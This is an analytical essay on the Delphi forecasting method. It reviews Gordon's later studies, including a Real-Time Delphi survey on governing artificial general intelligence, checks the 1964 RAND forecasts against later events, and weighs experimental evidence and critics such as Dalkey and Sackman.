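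One of the first full applications of the roundless method was a Millennium Project study of energy, which collected judgements about developments to include in a set of global scenarios. Gordon (2007), in *Energy forecasts using a "Roundless" approach to running a Delphi study*, found that the method produced rich information comparable to that from the slower conventional one. Gordon was assessing his own invention, and his finding concerns how much useful material the panel supplied rather than whether its forecasts were right, though useful material may be enough for writing scenarios.

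The Millennium Project later returned to the subject of terrorism by individuals in a Real-Time Delphi study that its Israeli branch started. *SIMAD and Lone Wolf Terrorism Prospects and Potential Strategies* describes the study's aims. In the study, 57 experts estimated when one person acting alone might kill or wound 100,000 people in a single attack. The average answer was 2067, but self-identified security experts gave much later dates or said "never". An average cannot include "never", so 2067 leaves out the most sceptical answers. The split between the security experts and the other participants is probably the more useful finding.

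### Gordon's last studies

Gordon's last paper on Delphi went back to rounds. In *Exploring a method to reduce inconsistency in the group Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Gordon and Simone Di Zio (2024) used Delphi to reduce contradictions in experts' answers. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, experts compare options two at a time and say how strongly they prefer one to the other. Someone who rates A twice as good as B, and B three times as good as C, should rate A six times as good as C, but may well answer "three times".

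Gordon and Di Zio used the answers from an early round to calculate a range within which each comparison would be more consistent with the others, then suggested that range to the panel in later rounds. They called this a nudge, a term from behavioural economics for steering people's choices without forcing them. They tried it on four short scenarios about managing genetic modification. In most cases the answers became more consistent, but sometimes too few people kept to the suggested range and a few contradictions remained. They recommended telling participants more explicitly to stay within the range, and perhaps rewarding them for it.

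Ordinary Delphi feedback, which Gordon started with, shows people what the others think and lets them decide what to make of it, while the nudge shows them where a coherent answer would lie. This may help someone who has made a slip, but an expert can also remove a contradiction by changing a comparison they had got right, so greater consistency is not evidence of better judgement. The paper came out some months after Gordon's death and is probably his last publication, according to The Millennium Project's notice *Exploring a method to reduce inconsistency* (2024).

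Real-Time Delphi has become the Millennium Project's usual way of consulting experts. The Millennium Project first used Gordon's website and has since moved to HalnyX, a commercial platform developed by 4CF. At the end of his life, Gordon was working on a Real-Time Delphi study of how the world should govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can deal with new problems about as well as people can, or better. The study was open from 15 November to 31 December 2023.

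The size of the panel depends on whether it includes people who signed in but answered nothing. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) records that 338 people from 65 countries signed in and 229 gave at least one answer. It also lists 113 who gave none, which would leave 225 who answered. The project's later *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* credits the assessments to 335 people, although about a third of those who signed in only read the questions and other people's answers. Those who answered gave 2,109 ratings and comments, about nine each.

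The study used the weaker form of anonymity. The report lists the participants in an appendix and includes one long comment with its author's name, much as Gordon had once suggested allowing.

Panel members rated possible rules on a scale of up to 10. The most popular rule, which 70 per cent rated 9 or 10, was that people or an automatic system should be able to switch off an AGI that breaks its operating rules. The comments included an objection that an off switch could do damage if someone pressed it by mistake or an attacker got hold of it, and a suggestion that operators should be able to switch off separate modules instead. Gordon valued this sort of exchange in Delphi, and it cannot be seen in the 70 per cent figure.

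Opinion was much more divided on the five models of global governance. Between 41 and 51 per cent of participants rated each model's effectiveness high or very high. A United Nations agency working with other international bodies got 47 per cent, and a decentralised system that nobody owns got 45 per cent, although the two are almost opposites. The report's summary says that most of the panel wanted both global and national governance while "some preferred a decentralized system", which makes opinion sound less divided than it was. Since participants could rate several models highly, the percentages do not show whether the two proposals had different supporters, which a breakdown like the one in the Middle East study could have shown.

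## Does Delphi make expert judgement more accurate?

Comparing the 1964 forecasts with the sixty years of events since then cannot show whether Delphi made them more accurate, because nobody collected forecasts from the same experts in another way. Researchers have therefore tested Delphi in experiments, mostly with students answering questions with known answers. The results mostly favour Delphi, but the gains are modest, and estimating a figure that is already on record is very different from long-range forecasting.

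### The 1964 forecasts, sixty years on

In his handbook chapter, Gordon briefly reviewed the 1964 study, listing thirteen forecasts that were on target and five "big misses". His list leaves out the predicted dates, so a forecast counts as a hit if the event happened at all. Gordon counted automated translation as a hit, although the science panel's median date for it fell between 1971 and 1975. Free translation on the web arrived only in 1997 and was poor for years afterwards.

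Oral contraceptives are another hit, although American regulators had approved the pill in 1960, four years before the report. The panel was asked about fertility control that was effective, simple and inexpensive, and it is much harder to say when that arrived. Short summaries can also credit the panel with things it never forecast. In its 2020 article, RAND credits one panelist with the idea of controlling gravity to lift enemy troops off the ground. The science panel did consider gravity control, but Gordon and Helmer added the military use themselves.

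A stricter check compares events with the panel's median and interquartile range.

| Forecast | Median (interquartile range) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 (1980–2000) | No commercial fusion power by 2025 |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 (1987–2000) | Not achieved; cloud seeding has limited effects |
| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 (1984–2000) | Decades late; general AI systems that can read such tests came in the 2020s |
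| General immunization against bacteria and viruses | 1994 (1983–2000) | Not achieved; vaccines still target particular diseases |
| Correcting some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 2000 (1990–2010) | Clear success in 2000 |

The forecast about hereditary defects was very accurate. The panel kept its median at 2000 even after reading a minority argument that doctors would have to treat the embryo. In 2000, French doctors reported that gene therapy had restored the immune systems of infants born without working ones, though some of the children later developed leukaemia. The doctors had treated the children after birth, so the panel was right to keep its date. The forecast for X-ray lasers was also good. The median fell between 1983 and 1986, and physicists in California demonstrated an X-ray laser in 1984, although the item also covered gamma-ray lasers, which nobody has yet built.

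In each of the other four cases, the event had not happened by the late end of the range. These cases are not a random sample, since three come from Gordon's own list of misses, so they can't give a failure rate for the whole study. But all four forecasts were too early. A different Delphi study, made in 1969, had a similar problem. Its contributors later reviewed their own predictions for Kreling, who found in *Should we trust the oracle?* that the forecasts had been over-optimistic and that many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

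The panel underestimated population growth. Its median forecast for 2000 was 5.1 billion people, but the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. The forecast implied a population of about 3.1 billion in 1963, so the panel foresaw roughly two-thirds of the growth. Assuming steady growth of 2 per cent a year, roughly the rate at the time, would have given about 6.4 billion, which is much closer. The panel also expected about 8 billion people in 2100, but RAND pointed out that there were already 7.8 billion in 2020.

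Some of the forecasts are impossible to score. The science panel's median date for reliable weather forecasts was 1975, but weather forecasting improved gradually and nobody had defined "reliable". The war panel put the chance of another major war within ten years at 10 per cent. No such war happened, but that was the likely outcome whether the true chance was 1, 10 or 30 per cent.

Both sides can therefore easily find examples that suit them. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes most arguments on the subject as anecdotal, with optimists listing prescient forecasts and sceptics listing failures. Accuracy also depends on the subject of the forecast. Albright (2002) examined technology forecasts from 1967 that did not come from a Delphi study. About 80 per cent of those on computers and communications were correct, but less than about half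 were in every other field. Albright attributes this to steady trends in the capability and cost of computing, which forecasters could extend. A Delphi study with many questions about computing might therefore be more accurate than a study that used another method to forecast medicine, purely because of the difference in subject.

In 1970, Ament compared the 1964 forecasts with those from a 1969 repeat of the study. The comparison could show how closely the two panels agreed, but it could not show whether most of the forecasts were right, because the predicted dates were still in the future.

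### Experiments with known answers

RAND tested Delphi much more directly in 1968. *An Experimental Study of Group Opinion* (Dalkey, 1969) describes experiments with 14 groups of 11 to 30 students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. The students gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions, such as how many telephones there were in Africa in 1965. They were unlikely to know the answers, but they knew enough to estimate them.

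The median of answers that people give without discussion is a strong benchmark for Delphi. It is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers. If the true figure is above the median, for example, everyone who answered below the median is further from the truth. A research team can get this median from one questionnaire, so Delphi's later rounds are worth the effort only if they improve on it.

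Dalkey compared median answers to 220 questions before and after feedback, and found a small improvement in accuracy. The median became more accurate on 89 questions, less accurate on 51, and stayed the same on 80. He reported this as an improvement in 64 per cent of the estimates that changed. Across all the questions, 40 per cent improved and 23 per cent got worse. The overall difference was too large to put down to chance, but Dalkey did not find its size particularly impressive.

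Dalkey tested whether the students had improved simply because they had a second try. He asked two groups to answer 20 questions again without feedback. One group improved on 9 questions and got worse on 9, and the other improved on 4 and got worse on 7. A comparison group with feedback improved on 8 and got worse on 5. The first two groups then received feedback before a third attempt, and Dalkey wrote that both showed definite improvement. His figures support this for only one group, which improved on 9 questions and got worse on 5. The other improved on 6 and got worse on 6. These results slightly favour feedback over repetition alone.

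Dalkey also compared Delphi with discussion. He divided ten graduate students into two groups of five, which took turns using each method. On 20 questions, the Delphi median was more accurate 13 times and the discussion group's answer 7 times. A fair coin would give 13 or more heads in 20 tosses about 13 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence by itself. In another experiment, 23 people answered alone, then saw the group's results and answered again, and finally discussed the questions in groups of two or three. After feedback, the overall median improved on 8 questions and got worse on 4. After discussion, it improved on 9 and got worse on 8.

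In a 1966 doctoral study by Campbell, graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators a few months ahead. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 and the discussion groups on 2. In *Delphi Assessment*, a highly critical report that RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) argued that the comparison was unfair because the discussion groups had no leader, had to spend a fixed time on each indicator, and had to vote at the end of each meeting. The indicators were also partly related, so the 13 successes were not 13 independent pieces of evidence. Sackman also pointed out that Campbell never compared either kind of group with a simple extension of past trends.

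Another objection to these experiments is that almanac questions are about the past. Dalkey and Brown therefore put 40 questions about the near future to eight groups of about 20 students and graduates (*Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, 1971). They obtained satisfactory answers for 32, and found Delphi at least as effective on these as on almanac questions. This makes the earlier results more relevant to forecasting, but students predicting the near future still differ greatly from physicists predicting fusion power decades ahead.

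### What the reviews found

By 2001 there were enough experiments for Rowe and Wright to count the results. Leaving ties aside, Delphi was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one. It was more accurate than statistical groups, in which people's separate estimates are simply averaged, in twelve studies and less accurate in two. The second comparison is more important because a plain average takes much less work to collect.

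A count like this does not show how much more accurate Delphi was, and it gives small and large studies the same weight. Twelve wins are compatible with a small average gain like Dalkey's. Woudenberg had reached a much less favourable conclusion in an earlier review, in 1991. According to Gordon, Woudenberg found that Delphi was no more accurate than other methods, and that the main claim made for it, that it removes the bad effects of direct discussion, "cannot be substantiated".

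Gordon thought that Woudenberg's criticisms deserved more research, and he conceded more than he needed to when he wrote that Delphi is probably no more accurate "than any expert, single or composite". He may be right if he meant the best expert on the panel, but a research team seldom knows in advance who that is, and taking the median is at least as good as picking one expert at random.

Dalkey tried to find the better experts by asking the students to rate their own competence or confidence. In every case, the students who rated themselves highly were no more accurate as a subgroup than the whole group. However, when a group's average self-rating on a question was high, the group's answer tended to be more accurate. Self-ratings may therefore help a research team decide which forecasts to trust.

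There is less evidence about Real-Time Delphi. In 2011 Gnatzy and colleagues compared it with Delphi in rounds and found no significant difference in the final results. This supports Gordon's view that rounds are optional. But the study compared only two versions of Delphi, so it does not show that either is more accurate than a plain average.

### Did people change their minds or give in?

When a panel's answers converge, the figures don't show whether its members learned something from one another or gave in to the majority. In the invented Mars panel, Expert D moved from 2050 to 2045. She may have found the argument about rockets convincing, or she may have seen that the median was 2040 and wanted to be closer to it.

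Sackman thought that most of the movement in panel members' answers was conformity, and compared Delphi with an experiment that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif published in the 1930s. Sherif showed people a fixed point of light in a dark room, where it appeared to move. People who were alone gave very different estimates of how far it moved, but when they heard one another's estimates in groups of two or three, they soon converged on a common figure. Sackman thought the median had the same effect in Delphi, because panel members took it for the correct answer. Holding out may also mean another tedious round for everyone. Woudenberg likewise attributed consensus to pressure on people with extreme answers.

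Gordon conceded that Delphi makes people with extreme opinions work harder than the others but, like Helmer, replied that people with strong opinions defend them instead of giving way. That helps accuracy only if the people with strong opinions are more often right.

In Dalkey's experiments, the students who kept their first answers had on average been somewhat more accurate than those who changed. Conformity can therefore improve a group's average even if nobody learns anything. Suppose the true figure is 100 and five people answer 90, 100, 110, 200 and 300. The mean is 160. If the first three keep their answers and the other two move to 160 because they dislike being outliers, the mean falls to 124, much closer to the truth. If the true figure is 250, the same behaviour makes the mean less accurate. A gain in accuracy therefore does not prove that anyone was persuaded by reasons.

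The median in this example stays at 110 throughout. As Dalkey pointed out, a median changes only if someone crosses it, so movement towards it cannot explain why the medians in his experiments improved. He found that the further a student's answer was from the median, the more it tended to change, and that distance from the true answer had a similar but much weaker effect. Dalkey suggested that the students had some relevant knowledge they had not used in their first answers, though he could not say how feedback brought it out. The people in Sherif's experiment had no such knowledge to draw on, because the light they were judging did not move.

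Still, the median had too much influence. Before feedback, a wide spread of answers meant that the group's error was likely to be large. After feedback, the spread shrank by more than the error did, and Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much. Anyone who reads the final interquartile range as a measure of uncertainty will therefore be overconfident. Dalkey proposed telling each person only how their answer ranked within the group, which would give them a reason to reconsider without showing them the median.

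Gordon valued Delphi mainly for the reasons that people exchange, but in Dalkey's experiment with students, sharing reasons did not make a group more accurate. One group saw only the median and quartiles, while another also saw a summary of the reasons for unusual answers. However, the students had no hard information to give one another, and Dalkey warned that piling "opinion on opinion" might be much less useful than sharing facts. An engineer who tells a panel that a rocket is already in testing, for example, is sharing a fact the other members may not have known.

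Researchers could separate the two causes by showing some panels a false median. If people moved towards it as readily as towards the real one, they would be following the majority, whatever reasons they gave. Researchers could also keep the median the same and vary the quality of the arguments, to see whether good ones persuaded more people than bad ones.

### Should Delphi meet the standards of a scientific test?

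Sackman made a broader complaint after examining about 150 Delphi studies. He judged the method by the standards that American psychologists had drawn up for tests and questionnaires. By those standards, a research team should define the group its experts come from, test its questions beforehand, report the statistical uncertainty of the results and check the answers against something other than opinion. He found that Delphi studies rarely did any of this. He also argued that only the first round provides independent judgements, because afterwards everyone knows what the others think. Most published studies left out the first-round spread, which could be very wide. In one study of future home computer services, first estimates of the average value of one type of transaction ran from one cent to 100 dollars.

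Sackman also doubted that the experts thought very hard. As a member of one panel, he timed himself answering 207 questions in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds each, and told the study's director that he had no confidence in his answers. Dalkey, however, found that students made the smallest errors on almanac questions when they had about 30 seconds for each. He warned that this result did not show how much time people need to forecast new technology.

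Sackman recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until someone had established its principles by experiment. This went further than his evidence supported. He acknowledged that he had not systematically compared Delphi with other forecasting techniques, and that he had suggested but not proved that most Delphi results were unreliable. An organisation that gave up Delphi would still need forecasts, and might get them from a committee that met none of the standards either.

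Gordon accepted some of the same standards. He told research teams to test their questions on a small group first and discuss with its members how they had understood them. But he rejected the comparison with an opinion poll, because Delphi needs knowledgeable people rather than a representative sample. This answers the complaint about sampling, but it also means that the median can't be taken as what experts in general believe. The complaint about checking results still stands, since a planner who builds a power station around a forecast of 1986 needs to know how often such forecasts come true.

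Gordon's final defence was that Delphi is good for other things, such as exploring what might affect population growth or working out how people could reach Mars. For those purposes, he wrote, "No better way exists to collect and synthesize opinions than Delphi." The review by Rowe and Wright that he cites supports the weaker claim that there is no clear reason to prefer other structured group techniques to Delphi.
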